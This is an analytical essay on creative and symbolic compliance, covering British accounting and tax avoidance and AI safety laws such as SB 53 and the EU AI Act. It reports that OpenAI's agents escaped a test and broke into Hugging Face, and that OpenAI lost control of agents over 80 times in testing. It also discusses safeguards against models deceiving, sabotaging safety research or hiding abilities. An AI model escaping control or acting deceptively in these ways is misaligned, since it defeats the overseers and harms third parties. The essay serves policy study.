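A firm that can afford good lawyers may be able to avoid a duty openly, rather than neglect it in secret and risk being found out, by arranging its affairs so that the wording of the law doesn't cover them. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, studied how British and Australian taxpayers and companies do this, partly with her colleague Christopher Whelan. She called it creative compliance, which means satisfying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. AI laws give developers several opportunities to do this, although the largest gap so far seems to be accidental.

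### Evasion, avoidance and honest disagreement

McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) describes four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, and some complain but pay anyway. Others break the law, for example by taking undeclared cash abroad in a suitcase. The rest hire lawyers to repackage their income so that the tax arguably doesn't apply.

The person with the suitcase relies on secrecy and has no defence if the tax office looks inside. A creative complier can show the office everything and argue that it is legal. The office has to defeat that argument before it can punish anyone, and often it doesn't try. Even a scheme that fails in court usually escapes the penalties and stigma of fraud, because its users were applying the law, however aggressively. Creative compliance therefore lowers the expected sanction by reducing both the chance of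 punishment and its severity.

Creative compliance is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement about what a law means. Every law contains words that careful readers can understand differently, and a firm that acts on the reading it believes is not avoiding the law. In creative compliance, advisers deliberately search the law for gaps, exemptions and exact definitions, then design a transaction to fit them. Signs of this include an arrangement that serves no purpose except to escape the rule and an interpretation that the firm adopts only once it needs it. Neither sign is conclusive, since firms normally present such schemes as honest readings of the law.

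### The orphan subsidiary

British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' profits and debts in its group accounts, so that it could not hide a bad investment in a separate company. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board of directors. During the 1980s, household-name companies avoided both tests with a device known as the orphan subsidiary. McBarnet describes one of the simplest versions:

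1. A sets up B with equal amounts of ordinary and preference shares. A takes the ordinary shares and its bank takes the preference shares, so A owns exactly half of the capital, which is not "more than half".
2. A and the bank each appoint half of the directors, so A does not control the composition of the board.
3. Each of A's directors has two votes, and each of the bank's directors has one. On a board of four, A's side wins every vote by four to two.
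4. B borrows money for a risky purchase. Neither the debt nor any later loss appears in A's group accounts.

Suppose A has assets of £200 million and debts of £100 million, and B borrows another £100 million to buy a business worth £100 million. Including B in the group's accounts would raise its debts from half of its assets to two-thirds. Banks use such ratios to decide how much a company may borrow, and investors use them to value its shares. Managers whose pay depends on the group's results also gain from leaving B out.

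An earlier prosecution made the device easier to defend. In the Argyll case of 1981, a court convicted directors for including in their accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired, despite their argument that they effectively controlled it. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Companies with orphan subsidiaries could therefore claim that the law forbade them to include B in their accounts.

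Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a broader one, based on whether the parent had a "participating interest" and actually exercised control. Advisers responded with the deadlocked joint venture, in which two companies each owned half of a third, each claimed not to control it, and neither included its debts in their accounts.

The orphan subsidiary depended on a precise boundary. Because the rule specified "more than half", A knew exactly how much of B it could own. A also needed expert lawyers and accountants, a cooperative bank, and a reason to stay just outside the boundary instead of well away from it. Its reason was to control B without reporting B's debts. When all of these conditions are present, moving the boundary may achieve little. For example, British employers once paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance, a tax on wages. When the government extended the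 tax to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange", employers switched to fine wine, which employees could easily sell but which was not traded on any such exchange.

Creative compliance gives a firm doing compliance triage a third option. The firm can perform a duty at cost c, neglect it and face an expected sanction of pF, or pay advisers a fee of a for a way around it and face a smaller expected sanction s. Hiring the advisers is cheapest when a + s is less than both c and pF. In the earlier invented example, assessing the risks of internal use cost $5 million and neglect had a 5% chance of punishment. With the European fine of $900 million, neglect would cost an expected $45 million. If a law firm can reduce that to $1 million for a fee of $500,000, hiring it is the cheapest option, at $1.5 million. With the Californian fine of $1 million, neglect costs an expected $50,000,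 which is less than the law firm's fee. Creative compliance should therefore be most common where enforcement is strongest, and raising fines may produce more of it.

### Compute thresholds

A threshold measured in computing operations is about as precise as a legal boundary can be. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure that comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. A developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross it, because the main training run takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and another 5 trillion tokens would put it over. A developer trying to stay under would have to leave some room, because SB 53 also counts later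 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The European threshold of 10^25 is less decisive. A model that reaches it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the provider can contest this. The Act as adopted also lets the Commission designate a model that took less computation if its abilities are comparable, so a provider that stops just short of 10^25 can't be sure of avoiding the rules for systemic-risk models.

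On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) told an online forum that the company had clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter there guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were among the exceptions.

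The effect on coverage depends on which duties apply to the company and which apply to the model. The table assumes a developer with revenue above $500 million that also sells its models in Europe.

| Developer | Framework and whistleblower duties (CA) | Release report and incident reports for this model (CA) | Article 55 duties for this model (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
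| Releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25, but has trained a larger one | Yes | No | Yes |
| Releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 and has never trained a larger one | No | No | Yes |
| Releases a model trained with 5 × 10^24 and has never trained a larger one | No | No | Only if the Commission designates it |

Anthropic is presumably in the second row for most of its 2026 releases. "Most" implies that at least one model crossed the threshold, and one is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic must therefore still publish a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and SB 53 doesn't require a report when it releases its other models. An equally efficient competitor that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the act.

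Developers usually keep their training computation secret, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. Someone who finds no release report doesn't know whether the developer broke the law or stayed below the threshold. New York City's hiring-algorithm law created the same uncertainty about employers that posted no bias audit.

The threshold may have helped keep the Hugging Face intrusion outside the law's scope. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10^26 operations alone had left the incident out of regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lawyers have mostly pointed instead to the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Either the threshold or the definition would have been enough to remove the duty to report, but only OpenAI knows for certain how much computation its research models used.

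None of this looks like creative compliance by Anthropic. The company volunteered figures that competitors would like to have. When it supported SB 53, it described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

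He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which let developers get more ability from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations one year would take 10^26 the next and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. A fixed threshold would stop covering models of that ability even if no developer altered a training run to avoid it. At that rate, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would give regulators about two more years.

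A lower threshold also has drawbacks. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued on 30 November that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed figure. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, since some of its leading models used less than a tenth of the operations he assumed. His concern about small companies is more persuasive, but a revenue test like California's would address most of it.

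### Standards that developers write and rewrite

Unlike a parent company in the 1980s, which had to work around a definition written by Parliament, a frontier developer writes its own safety framework and can change a commitment that becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A developer can meet these requirements while loosening a commitment that a new model was about to break.

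In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers weaken their commitments and whether they tell readers. Twelve developers published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Zhu collected the public versions and each company's explanation of its changes. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what had to follow from a result.

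Developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of the 306 material changes to existing text, or 75%. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or in a non-binding section. The share falls to a little under half when the 173 commitments that developers added are included, so the study doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall. A simple count can't settle that question, because losing one commitment to stop training a dangerous model could matter more than gaining ten about meetings.

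Zhu measured disclosure by asking whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes, including additions. The reader would not learn this for 252 of the changes (64%). The accounts at least hinted at about half of these, for example by mentioning that safeguards had become less prescriptive, but gave no indication of the other 118 (30% of all the changes).

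Developers' accounts of their revisions failed to identify 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were missed at a higher rate in seven of the eight revisions. Google DeepMind's framework had defined one danger threshold as AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. The next version of its framework replaced this with an optional clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

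Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven framework revisions, more than any other developer. It did not publish one for its largest revision, which made 86 material changes, and its written account did not identify 58 of them. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes when SB 53 already required a justification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 doesn't define "material" and applies the word to the framework as a whole, not to single commitments. Still, a missing justification is among the easiest breaches for an official to notice, and no authority is publicly known to have asked about this one.

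Anthropic's Claude models did the study's first round of coding and most of the checking, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. The coders often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, the distinction that separates 64% from 30%. The rate also depends on the unit, since 49% were silent when Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is better supported, since two other Claude models that coded a sample found nearly as high a share.

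Whether these revisions are creative compliance depends on the companies' motives, and Zhu draws no conclusion about those. Some early commitments were probably impractical, and a company that learns how to test models will sensibly replace vague promises with better ones. Changelog writers may also overlook details outside their own work, but that wouldn't easily explain why they omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits sociologists' finding that organisations tend to advertise the formal rules they adopt and say less about how they relax them.

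The motive hardly matters for compliance triage. Deleting a sentence that commits a developer to a test costs almost nothing, while running the test may cost millions. A developer that deletes the sentence before releasing the model has not breached its framework. California may eventually remove this option. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight".

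### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also interpret its framework in its own favour without changing it. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared not to have implemented them. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

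OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". Its safety report, published with the model, stated that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

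The critics rejected both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI published its interpretation for anyone to challenge, so this wasn't evasion. There is also a reasonable safety argument for it, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have resolved the ambiguity with one sentence months earlier but did so only on the day the stricter reading would have put it in breach. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for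 safety frameworks, so a developer can benefit from its own unclear drafting. In this case, OpenAI also designed the tests that decided whether the disputed condition applied.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 his office had announced no decision. To win, it would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading was correct or that OpenAI's experts were wrong about autonomy. In September, the Midas Project complained again, alleging that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That allegation should be easier to check, because it is about whether the assessments were published.

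### Principles instead of precise rules

Lawmakers who tire of closing loopholes one at a time often turn to broad principles. Britain's accounting regulator adopted FRS5, a standard requiring companies to report the substance of a transaction whatever its legal form. British company law also required accounts to give "a true and fair view", even if that meant departing from a specific rule. Australia's General Anti-Avoidance Rule can override a tax scheme that complies with every detailed provision.

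John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, made the best-known theoretical case for this approach in 2002. He argued that precise rules give more legal certainty than principles when the conduct is simple, stable and involves little money, but less when it is complex, changes quickly and involves large sums, because powerful firms keep finding ways around the rules. He thought that binding principles supported by non-binding rules would work better than principles alone. Frontier AI development is an extreme case of complex, fast-changing conduct.

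Vague boundaries can also make firms more cautious. A developer that doesn't know exactly where the law begins has a reason to keep its distance, just as a factory that can't control its emissions exactly has a reason to aim below its cap. McBarnet noted that uncertainty about Britain's accounting regime may have made companies more careful, at least while the regime was new.

The main objection to vague duties is that they are unfair. A company can't know in advance what "adequate" security requires, and an official who decides afterwards may apply a standard that nobody had stated when the company acted. Broad duties also let officials choose whom to pursue. Lawyers and accountants raised these complaints against Britain's principles-based approach to tax avoidance, and similar criticism helped delay FRS5, which took nine years and four drafts. McBarnet replies that governments adopted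 broad measures because firms had abused precise ones. That is a fair answer to an aggressive tax planner, but less so to a company that has never tried to avoid a rule and now has to pay for legal advice about what the law means.

Principles also tend to turn back into rules. Firms ask for guidance, the regulator provides examples, and advisers treat the examples as the new rules. In *Ramsay*, a British tax case of the early 1980s, the judges struck down circular transactions, noting that they had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Later schemes ran for longer and included a business purpose, which the participants carefully recorded in their minutes. The EU's AI Act could develop similarly, since Article 55 states its duties broadly and providers look to the Code of Practice for the details.

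Breaches of vague duties are also harder to prove, which lowers the expected sanction. The probability of punishment, p, is the chance that the authority notices the conduct, multiplied by the chance that it brings a case and the chance that it wins. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the authority brings a case for half of the conduct it notices. The precise rules are a deadline, the 30-day justification duty and a list of required tests. The broad principles are a duty to publish promptly, a ban on changing a framework mainly to escape a commitment, and a duty to assess risks adequately.

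| Conduct | Chance of noticing | Chance of winning: precise rule | Chance of winning: broad principle | p: precise rule | p: broad principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a report late | 90% | 95% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| Rewrites its framework, with a justification, to escape a commitment | 90% | 2% | 40% | 0.9% | 18% |
| Barely assesses the risks of internal use | 5% | 80% | 40% | 2% | 1% |

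Better wording can do a lot against creative compliance but very little against neglect that the authority doesn't detect. The principle makes punishment 20 times more likely for the rewritten framework, where the conduct is public and only the wording protects the developer. It makes punishment less likely for the late report, so a legislature would do well to keep the deadline and add the principle behind it. For internal use, neither version raises p above 2%, because the authority seldom learns what happened.

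Authorities may bring even fewer than the assumed half of these cases. Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which enforced the accounting rules from 1991, announced that it would use the "true and fair" principle against companies that complied only technically. McBarnet found that it had not done so by 2001. It had used the substance requirement in FRS5 once, against a small company. Its chairman called its powers "draconian", and the panel had reason to fear that a defeat in court would encourage other companies to copy the winning scheme.

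California is now testing broad principles on an AI developer. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. SB 53's precise definition of a reportable incident probably did not cover that event. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies instead on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, a version of the old objection that broad duties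 let officials choose their targets.

The suit also shows that a broad law is hard to enforce when the company holds the evidence. Bonta's office learned of the intrusion because there was a victim. OpenAI later told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If Bonta loses, the broader laws could become less of a threat than they were before he used them. As one British accounting regulator told McBarnet and Whelan, "A daft judge can kill a standard." A victory would give other developers reason to worry about conduct that SB 53 doesn't mention.

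## Compliance documents that do not change safety practice

Symbolic compliance means adopting policies, offices and documents that look like compliance without changing what the firm does. A company can appoint a compliance officer, write a policy and train its staff while the work that the law aimed to change continues as before. This defeats the law's purpose without the company hiding anything or paying anyone to find a loophole. AI safety laws are especially open to symbolic compliance because many of their duties begin with a document that the developer writes.

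### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist, worked out the process by studying employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work by race, sex and religion, among other grounds, but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these as protection against lawsuits, and eventually a large employer without them looked careless. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of these structures. Judges were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power, or when the claim depended on something the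 court could not observe directly.

*Constructing the Content and Meaning of Law and Compliance* (2021) describes a general pattern in which businesses develop a shared idea of what an unclear law requires, and courts and agencies eventually accept that idea as reasonable. By then it has become part of what the law means. More complex and ambiguous rules give lawyers and other intermediaries more room to shape the outcome.

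American courts gave employers considerable credit for having compliance policies, as Krawiec documented in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* in 2003. In a 1998 harassment case against Burlington Industries, the Supreme Court wrote that Title VII was "designed to encourage the creation of antiharassment policies and effective grievance mechanisms". A year later it held that an employer could avoid punitive damages for its managers' discrimination by showing good-faith efforts to comply. In 2003 an appeals court spared a hospital such damages because it had an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance policy and a diversity training programme. Many other courts found such programmes inadequate. Still, plaintiffs' lawyers started asking employers how much they spent on diversity training and how expert the trainers were, and the answers reveal little about whom an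 employer hires or promotes.

Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its daily work "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the structures people expect because doing so wins trust and support. The organisations then keep their daily work only loosely connected to those structures, since following them closely would often get in the way. For example, a hospital may count how many patients it treats without counting how many are cured.

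Decoupling can happen without anyone intending it, which distinguishes symbolic compliance from creative compliance. The accountants who designed orphan subsidiaries knew which debts they were keeping out of the accounts. A personnel manager, by contrast, may sincerely believe that the grievance procedure works. A developer's head of safety may also believe that the safety framework governs releases, while the engineers work to a launch date set by someone who had not yet read the framework.

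The remedies also conflict. A legislature that replaces precise rules with broad principles may get fewer loopholes but more paperwork. Principles make creative compliance harder, but a firm that doesn't know what "adequate" security means will look for something it can show an inspector, and a policy is the easiest thing to show.

By December 2026, AI safety law was about halfway through Edelman's process. The laws contained many ambiguous terms, and developers had written frameworks and set up committees, but no court had decided how much these prove. Under some laws, they could already help a developer. A large file of assessments would help it claim the good-faith exemption in the state acts' ban on misleading statements, and Article 101 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments in a code of practice when it sets a fine. In California's lawsuit against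 OpenAI, however, the attorney general cites the company's internal policies as evidence against it.

### When a compliance programme lowers the penalty

Krawiec mainly objected that American law rewarded compliance programmes without good evidence that they worked. Federal sentencing guidelines reduced penalties for organisations with "effective" programmes, and a programme could count as effective even if it had failed to prevent the offence before the court. Prosecutors also considered these programmes when deciding whether to charge a company. Yet Krawiec found little evidence that they reduced misconduct, and a growing body of evidence that they did not. The signs of a good programme are "easily mimicked", and after a violation a court can't easily tell whether the programme was genuine.

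In an invented example, a firm has a 10% chance each year of a violation that brings a $40 million fine. A working programme costs $1.8 million and halves that chance. A programme that exists only on paper costs $0.5 million and does not reduce it. The table gives the firm's total expected cost, in millions of dollars, under three policies a court might follow.

| Firm's choice | No discount | Half off the fine for any programme | Half off only for a working programme |
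|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Paper programme | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Working programme | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If the court gives no discount, the firm does best with the working programme. If the court halves the fine for any programme, the paper programme becomes the cheapest choice, and violations become twice as likely. The discount helps only if the court can tell the two programmes apart.

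Krawiec accepted that most managers probably want their firms to obey the law. She thought honest firms suffered too, because they had to buy whatever extra procedures had become standard in their industry or risk harsh treatment after an accident. American companies were then spending an estimated $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results. One weakness in her evidence is that good programmes uncover violations that bad ones miss, so comparing firms by their known violations may underrate the programmes that work.

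### Laws that require firms to plan

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* distinguishes management-based rules from two older kinds, technology-based and performance-based. For example, a technology-based rule on protecting model weights would make every developer store them on a particular type of encrypted hardware. A performance-based rule would require the weights to withstand, say, a month of attacks by a skilled team. A management-based rule requires the developer to study the threats, choose its own defences and write them down. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both take this last approach to most of their subjects, the Code in more detail.

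Regulators used management-based rules long before AI. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, give the example of section 112(r) of the American Clean Air Act, and compare it with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry's trade association. Responsible Care requires facility managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and have a strategy for telling the surrounding community about the dangers. Coglianese and Lazer studied cases in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concluded that management-based rules can work well where firms differ greatly and regulators find results hard to measure. Frontier AI fits both conditions, but a regulator that can't measure results also can't easily tell whether a firm's plan has had any effect.

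The best evidence that planning can change behaviour comes from toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws requiring factories to review their production processes, set their own goals for reducing pollution, and set procedures for doing so. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to such laws and some not. Plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more than the others, and the improvement lasted for some years. They were also more likely to create less waste in the first place, for example by changing a process to use less solvent. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* likewise reports strong evidence that state programmes of this kind, and a federal act of 1990, can affect toxic releases.

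These results are evidence against the view that planning duties produce only paperwork. However, the plants reported their own releases to a public register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring may raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases. The chemical plants also had a financial motive that AI developers mostly lack. A factory has paid for the solvent that leaves through its chimney, so a manager forced to look for waste may find changes that save money. A developer that studies how its models might escape control is more likely to find a reason to spend money or delay a release.

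In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when firms keep their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst for the firms that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

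On this evidence, the American state laws have a serious weakness, because the offices that receive developers' documents can't inspect the developers. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers and could provide the close surveillance that mattered in Short and Toffel's sample. Their result about threats is mildly encouraging about the many developers that wrote their first frameworks before any law required one, but less so about a company that writes its first in 2027 to avoid a fine.

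### What twelve frameworks promise

If frameworks are mainly symbolic, they are probably vague where a precise promise would be burdensome. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 Seoul summit. The team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework against each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

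Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best commitment made by any of the twelve on every criterion. Most companies could therefore roughly triple their scores by adopting commitments that a competitor had already made.

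| Area | Median score | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The frameworks were weakest on the most difficult and unfamiliar tasks. Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for dangers outside their existing categories, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But it did not state what probability of such harm it would accept, so nobody can show that a release exceeded the limit.

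Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%. Companies tended to describe research they intended to do instead of safeguards they would use. OpenAI scored highest in this category, with 30%, but in July 2026 its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Anyone using the scores to guess which company would first lose control of an agent would have ranked OpenAI last. One incident can't show that the score was meaningless, however, and OpenAI may run more dangerous tests than its competitors or disclose more of what goes wrong.

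The governance results don't fit the theory of symbolic compliance very well. The employers Edelman studied started with offices and procedures because these were cheap and easy to display. AI companies could have copied such structures from banks, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but most had not done so in their frameworks. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Perhaps they saw little benefit in documenting such structures before SB 53 took effect. If courts and regulators begin to reward them, governance scores should rise faster than scores for setting measurable limits on risk, which would be a sign of symbolic compliance.

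Some promises are worded so that a company can keep them without changing its safety practice. Anthropic committed to an outside review roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had completed every required assessment without asking whether any of them was good. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

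Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, so a score of 34% does not show that a company broke any law. They had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework they ranked third, which they disclose. Their scores are already somewhat out of date, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework they had assessed and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

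### What a score can show about conduct

A framework is good evidence of what a company has promised and, under SB 53, evidence of what it can be punished for neglecting. If a framework contains no commitment to look for unknown risks, a developer that never looks has not broken it. The scores therefore roughly measure how much a framework exposes the company to enforcement.

A precise commitment earns a high mark from SaferAI, but it also gives California's attorney general something to enforce. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague, since a company that writes "we may consider pausing" can't easily breach that sentence. Public rankings push companies towards precision by embarrassing those near the bottom. But a company can raise its score by writing better promises without doing better work, much as nursing homes improved only the kinds of care whose scores the government published.

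The scores are much weaker evidence of conduct, because a company's documents can leave out careful work it does or describe work it never does. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. xAI and the Korean company Naver scored zero on security measures because they gave no details, while Amazon scored 74% after giving nearly three pages of them. The gap shows that Amazon was more open, but it doesn't prove that Naver's models are easier to steal.

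A promise may achieve little even if the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for having a danger threshold without judging whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model, and for hiring auditors without judging whether they were competent or independent. Rankings also depend on which evidence is counted. On their frameworks alone, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considered other evidence about the companies' safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

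The companies with the strongest safety commitments are not necessarily the safest. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from a company outside the five that SaferAI considered the leaders in AI capability. Smaller developers may have found better ways to manage risk. They may also find it easy to promise precautions against abilities that their models don't yet have.

### What happens inside companies

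*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do "responsible AI" work. This is the industry's term for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. In the early studies, this work usually depended on a few enthusiasts, and many developers had never tested a model for bias. Since about 2023, researchers have found dedicated jobs, internal policies, review boards and regular testing. Some companies judge employees partly on the quality of their documentation.

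These changes did not bring enough time or money. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the latest, reported that companies gave responsible-AI work too little support compared with building and releasing products. Staff described deadlines set by product teams and resistance from managers when a test might delay a launch. In studies by Lancaster and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, staff said they had done superficial checks for bias because they lacked time for deeper ones. Others feared that their work was turning into a "check-the-box" exercise.

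A shortage of expertise can have the same result. Agathe Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each meant, then used the measures they picked to justify calling the model fair. Their reports would have looked thorough to an official who counted the tests. In finance, healthcare and hiring, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. This is nearly a typical case of symbolic compliance, though it seems to have resulted more from neglect than from calculation.

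Most of this evidence comes from interviews, typically with a few dozen people, and staff who work on responsible AI have an interest in asking for more resources. The figure of 120 studies shows that the complaint is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much testing companies skipped. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Most of the studies also concerned older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study. Safety teams there may have more influence than a fairness specialist at a bank, or they may face tighter deadlines.

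The review also gives a reason not to dismiss compliance documents. Staff in several studies used the threat of regulation to win money and attention from managers whom ethical arguments had not moved. Companies hired people and wrote policies to prepare for laws that nobody was yet enforcing. A safety framework written mainly for show can help in the same way, because an engineer who wants to delay a release can point to a published promise. Outsiders can use it too, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they identified. That would make it harder to pass off an empty assessment as compliance.

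## Which AI duties firms are likely to neglect

A developer short of time is most likely to neglect a duty when outsiders can't see the breach, an authority would struggle to prove it, complying costs more than the penalty, nobody has a reason to complain, and the work does nothing for the business. Scoring the twelve duties in AI safety law on these five points gives a ranking that can be partly tested against the record of 2025 and 2026. Much of the record fits, but the largest exception is that several leading developers went months without performing a duty whose breach anyone could see.

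### Scoring the twelve duties

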